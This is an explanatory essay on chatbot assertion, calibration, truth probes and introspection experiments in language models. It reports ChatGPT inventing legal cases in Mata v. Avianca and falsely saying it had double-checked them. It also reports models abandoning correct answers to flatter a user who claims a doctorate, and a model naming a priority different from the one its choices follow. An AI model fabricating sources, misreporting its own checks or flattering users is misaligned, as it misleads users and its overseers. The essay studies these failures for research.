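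*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that users already treat a chatbot's answers as assertions, because they form beliefs and make decisions based on them and challenge those that seem wrong. On this view, users can't consistently stop treating the answers as assertions when it suits them. But people also rely on fuel gauges and stop trusting bad ones, without treating the readings as assertions. Users treat a chatbot differently from a gauge if they hold it responsible for its answers, rather than just adjusting how much they rely on it. Most users probably do some of both.

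Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains the first reaction as make-believe. Users treat the chatbot as a character who talks, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this account makes a chatbot no different in kind from a calculator. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the outputs have no literal meaning, some pretence of this kind is the only explanation left.

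### Speaking on someone else's behalf

If the model doesn't assert anything, perhaps somebody asserts things through it. In 2013, Philip Nickel described a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for a bag of flour. The daughter speaks, but the father is responsible for the request. Nickel suggests that a person or company may be responsible for a machine's speech in the same way, although sometimes nobody is.

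Attributing a model's assertions to the organisation that uses it works well when the organisation has adopted the output in advance. Williams and Bayne cite a police department whose computer issues traffic fines. The department stands behind each notice's claim that a certain driver broke the law. But when a student asks a general-purpose chatbot about medieval trade, nobody at the company has seen the answer or agreed to it. The company may be liable for making a faulty product, but that doesn't mean it has asserted that wool prices rose in 1315.

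Butlin and Viebahn add that a proxy who reads out a script only passes on someone else's words, whereas one who is free to decide what to say makes her own claims about what the person she represents thinks, and others can blame her for getting them wrong. A chatbot that composes its own answers is more like the second kind of proxy, which brings back the questions about whether it can assert. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, people can't make sense of their exchanges with chatbots without attributing the speech to the chatbots. So we have to either widen our notion of responsibility or accept that chatbots' outputs aren't real speech.

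### Mata v. Avianca

Nagel compares human reflection with an exchange between ChatGPT and the lawyer Steven Schwartz. Schwartz's client was suing Avianca because a service cart had hit his knee on a flight in August 2019. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because the Montreal Convention, an international treaty, allows only two years for such claims. Schwartz usually worked in state courts, and his firm's subscription to a database of federal cases had lapsed. ChatGPT invented cases for him, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, in which a court had supposedly extended the two-year limit. When Schwartz asked for the text of the decision, ChatGPT wrote two useful paragraphs of it.

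Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the court ordered Schwartz's side to provide copies. Schwartz had ChatGPT generate the copies that his side filed. The docket numbers led to different cases or to nothing. He asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real only after this, and it falsely replied that it had double-checked.

In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm $5,000. LoDuca had signed the filings because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. He had done none of the research, but signing made him answerable for their contents. The judge objected especially that the lawyers kept defending the cited cases after others questioned them.

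Brandom's account fits the lawyers well. When they filed the brief, they committed themselves to the claim that a court had extended the limit. The order to produce copies was a demand for reasons, and when they couldn't meet it, they should have withdrawn the claim. Schwartz apparently believed what he wrote, so he wasn't lying about the cases when he first cited them. But he didn't know that *Varghese* existed, because the case was fictitious. It was also hardly reasonable to rely on ChatGPT once opposing counsel had failed to find the case.

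It is harder to say whether ChatGPT asserted anything. Its answer about double-checking was the kind of sentence a speaker uses to defend a claim, but it had not checked, so the answer gave Schwartz no further reason to trust the first one. If ChatGPT asserted anything, it broke every norm under discussion, since what it wrote was false and nothing supported it. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, it asserted nothing, because it had no interests that the court or Schwartz could damage. The proxy account doesn't help, since OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, had never endorsed the claim about *Varghese*, and the judge fined only the lawyers and their firm.

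Luke could have shown his friend the article about Peano, but ChatGPT couldn't have shown its source, even for a real case it had learned about in training. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) offers the explanation that a model trained on text inherits what people have told each other, but not the standing of someone who gives testimony. Training is likely to preserve the general patterns of testimony better than it preserves who said what, where it appeared and what later cast doubt on it. A bare model can therefore write like a lawyer citing a case without retaining the information anyone would need to trace the claim.

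### What retrieval and citations change

Many current systems use retrieval, which means they search a database or the web before they answer. The program adds the documents it finds to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with links to them. This lets the system do what Luke can do, because a user who asks for grounds gets a document that somebody else wrote and that she can read for herself. The essay by anotherpanacea argues that retrieval also changes the verdict on picturing, because a model connected to a case database belongs to a larger system whose output real documents can correct.

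A link to a real document doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. A lawyer who gets a citation from such a system has to check whether the case exists, whether the decision says what the answer claims, and whether a later court has overruled it. Retrieval helps most with the first check. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading legal research tools in 2024 and found that, although the tools searched real legal databases, between 17% and 33% of their answers were false or wrongly sourced, including answers that cited a real source that didn't support them. Newer tools may do considerably better, but this kind of error is easy to overlook because the link works.

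Automatic checking can fail in the same way. In September 2023, Google gave its chatbot Bard a button that searched the web and coloured its statements green if the search seemed to support them. Nagel reports that reviewers found obviously invented statements coloured green, even where the first search result contradicted them.

A citation may also support an answer without being the model's reason for it, because the model could produce the answer from its training and then attach a document that happens to agree. Researchers can test for this by changing the document. If they edit the retrieved decision so that the court refuses to extend the two-year limit, and the model still writes that the court extended it, the answer didn't depend on the decision. That result matters more to the question of whether the model has grounds of its own than to a lawyer, who mainly needs to know whether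 the unedited decision supports the claim, since she can rely on the decision directly.

In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) proposes that in areas such as health, law and politics, a system may assert or deny something only if it can produce a certificate that the public can inspect and contest, such as a set of records together with a computation that others can audit. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". High confidence isn't enough on its own, even if it is well calibrated.

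Jülich also shows that such a system can't always answer yes or no. If it did, and every answer came with a sound certificate, running the system would settle every question in its area. Where no method can do that, the system has to leave some questions undetermined, whatever confidence threshold its designers set. In Schwartz's case, a decision from an official database, with the relevant passage marked, could certify "A court has extended the limit". Certifying "No court has ever extended it" would require searching a complete set of decisions. If the database had gaps, the system should answer "Undetermined".

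This rule would give a system's answers much of what Brandom means by entitlement, because anyone who doubted an answer could follow the certificate and challenge it. But it wouldn't make the system responsible for the answers. If the marked passage came from a decision that a higher court had since reversed, the lawyer who signed the brief would still have to explain this to the judge.

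## Can a language model tell which of its own answers are true?

A language model can hedge an answer or attach a percentage to it. Hedges and low percentages help other people find mistakes only if the model attaches them to false answers more often than to true ones. The same condition applies to John's "It looks green" in the tie shop.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, assigns 80% confidence to each answer, and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 20 errors. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

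Suppose another model also gets 80 right, but assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since its average confidence is 98.2% and its "95%" answers are never right. But its discrimination is perfect, so anyone who noticed the pattern could catch all 20 errors by checking the answers below 97%.

Researchers use several numbers to measure these abilities:

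- The expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. It is 0 for the "80%" model. For the other model it is about 0.18, if one band covers everything from 90% to 100%.
- The AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the retinal studies. Here it is the probability that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the "80%" model and 1 for the other.
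- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The "80%" model gets 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the other gets 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.95² ≈ 0.18.

The model that can't separate its errors from its correct answers at all gets a slightly better Brier score, so a good Brier score or ECE doesn't by itself show that a model can tell which of its answers are true.

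Real models can be badly calibrated and still discriminate to some extent. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each, then attempted them all. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or badly worded. The model settled 9 of the other 87, about 10%, although its average stated probability was 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

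The model's predictions of its own success had an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with a limited budget would do well to start with those 17, though the model would have been expected to solve at least 12 of them if its estimates had been accurate. With only nine successes, these rates are rough. The model was also predicting whether it would succeed, which is a different task from judging an answer it has already written.

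### Output probabilities, stated confidence and probes

Researchers look for a model's uncertainty in three main places, and the most direct is the probabilities it computes for its output. If a model gives "Hono" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "lulu" 0.99, the probability of "Honolulu" is 0.6 × 0.99 ≈ 0.59. This is the probability that the model will write those tokens, which can differ from the probability that the answer is right. For example, a model asked to name the first US president may split nearly all its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", even though both name the same person.

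Another method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is true. This works with any chatbot, including those whose makers publish no probabilities. The third method is to train a probe on the activations, which requires access to the network's internals and answers that people have already marked as right or wrong.

Early results with output probabilities were poor. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were not well calibrated when they answered questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results for Anthropic's models, the largest of which had 52 billion weights. When a model chose among lettered options, so that each answer was a single token, its probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Larger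 models did better than smaller ones. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

On open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability it assigned to the word "True" as its confidence. This separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, especially if the model was first shown several other answers it had given to the same question. The task was harder than judging answers written by people, because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

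They also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, a model could partly predict which questions about mathematics, code and stories it would get right, but its probabilities on these new subjects were poorly calibrated. A model could do this by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without any information about itself. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's, so some of what it had learned was specific to itself.

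### Confidence in recent models

Results for the models of 2026 are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of many models with that of one human tester. A useful baseline for its Brier scores is someone who gives every answer the same confidence, equal to their overall accuracy a. They would be perfectly calibrated and get a Brier score of a(1 − a). The last column below gives this baseline, calculated from the published accuracies.

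| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with equal confidence in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Human tester | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |

Opus 4.6 did much better than its baseline, so its confidence must have been higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The older Sonnet 4 would have scored slightly better if it had stated 58% confidence every time. The human tester had the lowest ECE, but one tester is weak evidence about people in general.

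These results don't carry over to every task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. When the evidence was easy to find, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98.5, and 82.9% of them were right. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 22 of them were wrong. It rated only five answers below 90, and four of those were wrong. Low confidence was a good warning, but it flagged only 4 of the 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

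The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are close to those in the opening example, where a model gives all its answers the same confidence, except that Sol is also overconfident. A developer could fix the overconfidence by relabelling "98%" as "82%". That would improve the calibration, but the 22 errors would be just as hard to find, because relabelling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

### Training a probe to detect truth

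If a model's words don't reveal which of its answers are wrong, its activations still might. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe the usual way of building a truth probe:

1. Collect statements that are known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the final full stop. By then the model has been able to gather information from the whole sentence.
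3. Subtract the average of all these activations, which leaves a list of numbers h for each statement.
4. Find a list of weights w that makes σ(w·h) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
5. Test the probe on statements it hasn't seen, preferably about other subjects.

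The weights w define what researchers call a truth direction. A statement counts as true if its activations lie far enough along it.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built a well-known early truth probe in 2023, using a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one topic. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives its accuracy as 71%, compared with 53% when they showed the model a few examples and asked whether each statement was true. The activations apparently contained information that was missing from the model's replies.

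The statements in this test included no negations. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had learned something that matched truth in the original sentences but not reliably in the negated ones.

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on the early layers of a Llama model, using sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". It separated true from false almost perfectly on other sentences of that form. On sentences with "not", its AUROC was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. We would expect this if the early layers represent whether Paris and France belong together, regardless of what the sentence says about them. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms.

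This helps explain why researchers disagreed. *Truth is Universal* (2024) argued that models represent truth in a way that holds for sentences with and without "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the layer studied in that paper lies in the middle of the change, where the two signals are about equally strong. They also found that truth became detectable only in later layers for arithmetic and for counting how many cities on a list are in a given country. A probe trained on simple facts became much less reliable as statements took more steps to check.

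A probe can also succeed by detecting wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked for this by training classifiers on the words alone and comparing them with truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. One pair of probes, trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, was 97% accurate on translations from Spanish, while the wording classifier was 49% accurate. So the probes had found something beyond wording that number comparisons and translations share.

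Probes trained on "larger" alone gave very different results when tested on "smaller". The probe for a model with 13 billion weights was 7% accurate, and the probe for a model with 70 billion was 55% accurate. The classifier based on wording got 0%, presumably because a pair of numbers that makes "larger" true makes "smaller" false. Training on both kinds of sentence prevents a probe from using this shortcut, but researchers can only rule out the shortcuts they have thought of.

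### Chicago and Portland

Truth probes classify statements that researchers supply. To catch a model's own mistakes, a probe has to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, which researchers often call hallucinations. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that how well a probe does this depends on how the mistake arises.

If a model has to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" and has no information about her, it may write "Portland" simply because Portland is a city. If it has to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it may write "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training text. That answer is wrong, since he was born in Honolulu, but the same association gives the right answer to "Barack Obama taught in the city of".

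To sort errors into these two kinds, Cheang and colleagues interfered with attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The test works as follows:

1. The model completes a sentence, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to all possible next tokens.
2. They block attention from the subject, here "Barack Obama", so that information about him can't reach the place where the model produces its answer.
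3. They record the probabilities again and measure how far they have shifted, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if nothing has changed.
4. If the shift for a wrong answer is larger than the average shift for right answers, they call the error associated, because the answer depended on what the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise they call it unassociated.

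They ran 12,293 prompts made from Wikidata, a public database of facts, through small versions of two models, LLaMA and Mistral. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the results as AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated errors | LLaMA, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors |
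|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

All five signals detected errors like "Portland" well. For errors like "Chicago", the answer's probability was useless, and even the best probe was far from reliable. The subject's popularity, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page, detected unassociated errors nearly as well as some probes, without using the model's activations. The probes may therefore be detecting, in large part, whether the model has learned much about the subject.

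Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. Part of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting, which selects the errors that depend most on the subject. But altering the activations directly at the subject and at the last token had similar effects on both kinds of answer, which the sorting didn't guarantee. The activations still carry some information about correctness, since an AUROC of 0.69 is above chance.

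Associated errors, which are hard to detect, are most common on popular subjects, where people might expect a model to be most reliable. On the least popular subjects, LLaMA's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. On the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. So about 1 in 100 errors about the least popular subjects was associated, compared with nearly 3 in 10 about the most popular. A detector that developers test mainly on obscure people will therefore seem more accurate than it is on questions about famous people.

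The researchers also tried to train LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but it also refused 28% of the questions on which it made associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. For a question about a well-known subject, a refusal was therefore almost no evidence of whether the answer would have been wrong. When trained on associated errors instead, LLaMA refused only 33% of the questions on which it made such errors.

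The study covered small models and short factual completions, and it didn't test stated confidence. Larger models may make fewer associated errors or separate them better. GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers at 98% confidence look like the same problem, but nobody can sort them this way without access to the model's attention.

### Is there a signal for truth itself?

Other researchers think models do represent truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a larger Llama model using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Shared wording probably doesn't explain this result, because true sentences such as "A triangle has three sides" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" have no obvious wording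 in common that false sentences lack.

The same probes, trained on the five kinds of statement, failed on flattery. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a made-up user had claimed a doctorate and endorsed a different answer. Sometimes the model switched to the user's answer. The probes could hardly distinguish these switches from cases where the model kept its original answer, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues treat the switches as lies, but deferring to someone with a doctorate can be reasonable, so the model may sometimes have revised its estimate instead of hiding it.

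When the researchers trained one probe on all the kinds of statement and deception, it worked on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside others that apply only to particular subjects, and that a probe trained on one subject finds a mixture of the two. This explains the conflicting results well. However, the probe may not detect a new kind of falsehood, since it needed examples of flattery before it could detect flattery.

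Cheang and colleagues' finding is compatible with much of this. False statements in tests of truth probes often combine things that have little to do with each other, such as Paris and Australia, so a probe could reject them because the association is weak. But association can't be the whole explanation, because probes on the middle layers also correctly classify true sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", where the association is just as weak. A harder test would use many false statements like "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", where the association is strong.

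Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found more direct evidence that models contain information about the truth of their answers that they don't express. They asked three small models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and collected 1,000 sampled answers to each. For each question, they defined a model's knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

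If the candidates include two right answers, such as two spellings of a name, and three wrong ones, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A method that ranks the right answer higher in five of them has K = 5/6. The researchers calculated K using the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave to "True" when they asked about an answer, and then using a probe on its activations. The probe did better for all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma.

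For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add it to the list.

Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, while Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so this result need not conflict with the poor detection of associated errors. A probe of a model's activations might score Honolulu above Chicago as Obama's birthplace, and still score Chicago above a correct answer about somebody obscure. The probe could then choose the better of two candidates without being able to tell whether a single answer is true, which is what a user who receives only one answer needs to know.

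### Whose information is it?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief. If a probe ranks the right author first but the model always names someone else, the probe's ranking alone may not be enough to show that the model believes the right answer.

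The state should usually be accurate about things the model has had a good chance to learn. Researchers can check this only on settled facts, where the true answers also have other properties in common, such as being easy to look up.

A truth probe should be coherent, meaning that its labels respect logic and don't change when a statement is reworded. For example, if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Early truth probes failed to meet this requirement.

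**Uniformity** means that the same method of detecting the state should work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for our convenience, since a model could represent truth differently for cities and for numbers.

**Use.** The model should rely on the state in deciding what to write, which a successful probe can't establish.

One proposed experiment tests whether a model uses its representation of truth. Suppose a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher finds the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes them along the truth direction towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on the altered state.

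Ying and colleagues did a simpler experiment of this kind. Pushing activations along a direction specific to one subject made their model more confident of correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general truth direction made it slightly worse at this. There are therefore signs that the model uses the specific directions, but they do poorly on uniformity. The general direction does best on uniformity, but the experiment gave no sign that the model uses it. Neither kind of direction clearly meets all four conditions for belief. However, a failed intervention is only weak evidence that a model doesn't use a direction, because the push may have disturbed something else or altered the wrong layer.

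Some philosophers prefer to attribute beliefs to a system based on its behavior rather than its internal workings. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tried this by having language models choose between options such as two drugs that differed in safety, efficacy and other attributes. A simple statistical model of each system's past choices predicted 80.4% of its new ones, so the choices followed stable priorities. But the attribute that a system named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the inferred priorities, which are estimates. Still, a system can apparently act on a consistent priority and name a different one when asked.

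When a probe recovers the correct author but the model never names that author, the information fails the condition of use, at least for that question. The information is in the network, because the probe can't recover what isn't there. But the researchers supplied the labels that taught the probe which patterns go with right answers. They learn from the probe that the model's answer is wrong, while the model writes the same name it would have written without the probe.

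Engineers can change this by using the probe's scores to decide what the system outputs. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the model's usual method of answering. A program could also withhold any answer that scores too low. The combined system would then tell some of its true answers from its false ones, although the language model itself would be unchanged. How much this helps depends on the kind of errors the model makes. With LLaMA's best probe, a random associated error would still score higher than a random correct answer about 3 times in 10.

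## Can a language model vouch for reports about its internal states?

A chatbot's answers about itself are harder to check than its answer about Barack Obama's birthplace, which anyone can look up. When it writes that it chose a word on purpose or that it feels uneasy, users have only the text as evidence.

A language model can be wrong about states inside its own network, because its reports may not be connected to those states. Similarly, a car carries its own fuel, but the dashboard shows the fuel level only if a float and a wire connect it to the tank. Researchers have recently run many experiments to test whether anything in a language model connects its states to its reports about them.

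### True reports that don't depend on what they describe

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true of the state.
- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
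- Internality: this dependence runs through the network's activations, not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the network registers that it is in the state before or while it writes the description, instead of just turning the state into words.

A description can be accurate without being grounded. Lindsey's example is a chatbot that describes itself as a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. The description is true, but the model produces it because of its training, without examining its own design. A different type of network trained on the same examples would presumably describe itself the same way and be wrong. Users can still rely on the chatbot's description if its developers chose the examples knowing what they had built, but then the developers are vouching for it.

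The third criterion excludes a model that reads its own earlier answers, finds them strange and concludes that a user has tricked it into ignoring its rules, because any reader of the conversation could conclude the same. For the fourth, Lindsey imagines someone stimulating a network so that it tends to write "love", and then asking what it is thinking about. It might begin with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would be true and depend on the state, but the network wouldn't have recognised the state before completing the sentence.

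### Concept injection

To test grounding, Lindsey put known states into Anthropic's Claude models and asked about them. The technique is called concept injection:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. The remaining list of numbers, v, is a vector that represents the concept of bread.
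3. In a new conversation, he explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the network. He asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, he replaces the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.
5. He also asks the question without injecting anything, as a control.

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models Lindsey tested reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials.

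An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. A model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. So in another version, he asked the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of the injections.

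These successes are good evidence of grounding, because Lindsey changed the state and the report changed with it. They also meet the internality criterion, since the model reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed it. Lindsey says the evidence for the fourth criterion is only indirect. A model can't answer a yes-or-no question about unexpected thoughts just by outputting "bread", so some further processing must occur.

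Most trials failed, though. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The successful answers also contained details that nobody could verify, such as the claim that a thought felt "overly intense". When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

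In another experiment, Lindsey wrote "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where the word made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted it as intentional. So the model's answer depended on its earlier activations, as grounding requires, but the second answer was wrong because Lindsey had chosen the word.

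### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

An injected concept makes a model more likely to use the matching word, so naming the concept correctly is weaker evidence of introspection than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They scored whether the model detected an injection separately from whether it identified the concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable answers and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. It reported no injections in 30 control trials.

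When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it could partly identify the correct concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things.

Two more experiments suggest that detection and identification work differently. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a middle or late layer. The right concept also came later in the answer than wrong guesses did, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12. This fits the idea that the model first detects that something is unusual and then, if the injection continues for long enough, ends up using the word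 for the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald still call this introspection. They compare it to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's well-known account of human self-knowledge. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's 1970s studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. People can evidently know that they prefer something and be wrong about why.

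For the models, a "yes" and a "no" have very different value as evidence. Suppose that a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials, and that a model detects 53.9% of the injections and never gives a false alarm. A "yes" then makes an injection certain. After a "no", the probability of an injection is still

(0.5 × 0.461) / (0.5 × 0.461 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 32%.

A "yes" is not very reliable, since 30 control trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. At one setting, injections also led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported an injected thought in itself more often than it made either claim, so a readiness to agree can't explain all its reports at that setting. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

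### An unusual state or an altered one?

In Lindsey's trials, the network's state was unusual when he had altered it and normal when he hadn't. A model that could only detect unusual states would therefore have given the same answers as one that could detect alterations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial to separate these explanations. In this "gaslight" condition, they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept, but didn't alter its activations directly.

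Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did well on the original test but often reported an injected thought in the gaslight trials. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulation of the text and no intervention. Llama performed near chance and picked "injection" too often, while Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention".

This is strong evidence that these models' reports don't specifically track injections. It is weaker evidence that the models have no access to their own states, because a prompt about an obsession also changes a network's activations. A dizzy person can correctly report that she feels strange without knowing whether she has a fever or somebody has drugged her. Singh and colleagues accept that detecting the source of a state is different from representing the state, and they don't claim to have shown that models can't introspect.

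Their other objection concerns what counts as introspection. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might detect injections reliably, and its output would depend on the network's internal state, but the rule doesn't seem to represent that state. Singh and colleagues therefore require second-order computation, meaning that the network has a state that is about another of its states. Accuracy alone can't establish this, because a simple rule can be just as accurate.

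The theories of content that apply to a classifier's cat state also apply here. On a teleosemantic view, a state is about injections only if selection favoured it for responding to them. Ordinary training contains no injections, so it could hardly have given any state that function. It might have favoured a state that responds when activations don't fit the text, since that could help a model recover from errors. An injection would then trigger a state whose function is to detect such mismatches, just as a fox triggers the cat state. This is speculative, but it would explain why an odd prompt sometimes has the same effect as an injection.

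### Locating an injection

Asking a model where an injection took place avoids the problem of models answering "yes" too readily. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies from every stage of its training. They gave it nine short, numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations for one of them and asked it which one. The vector was four times as large as a typical activation vector, and guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

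| Stage of training | Layer of the injection | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the probe could find the location of the injection in the activations, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. Similarly, the height of the car's bumper carries information about the fuel, but no part of the car uses that information. The probe had some advantage over the model, though, because it learned from 288 labelled trials while the model got no examples. The model had also seen only a tiny part of its training text, which totalled more than 4 trillion tokens by the end, so it may not have been able to understand the question.

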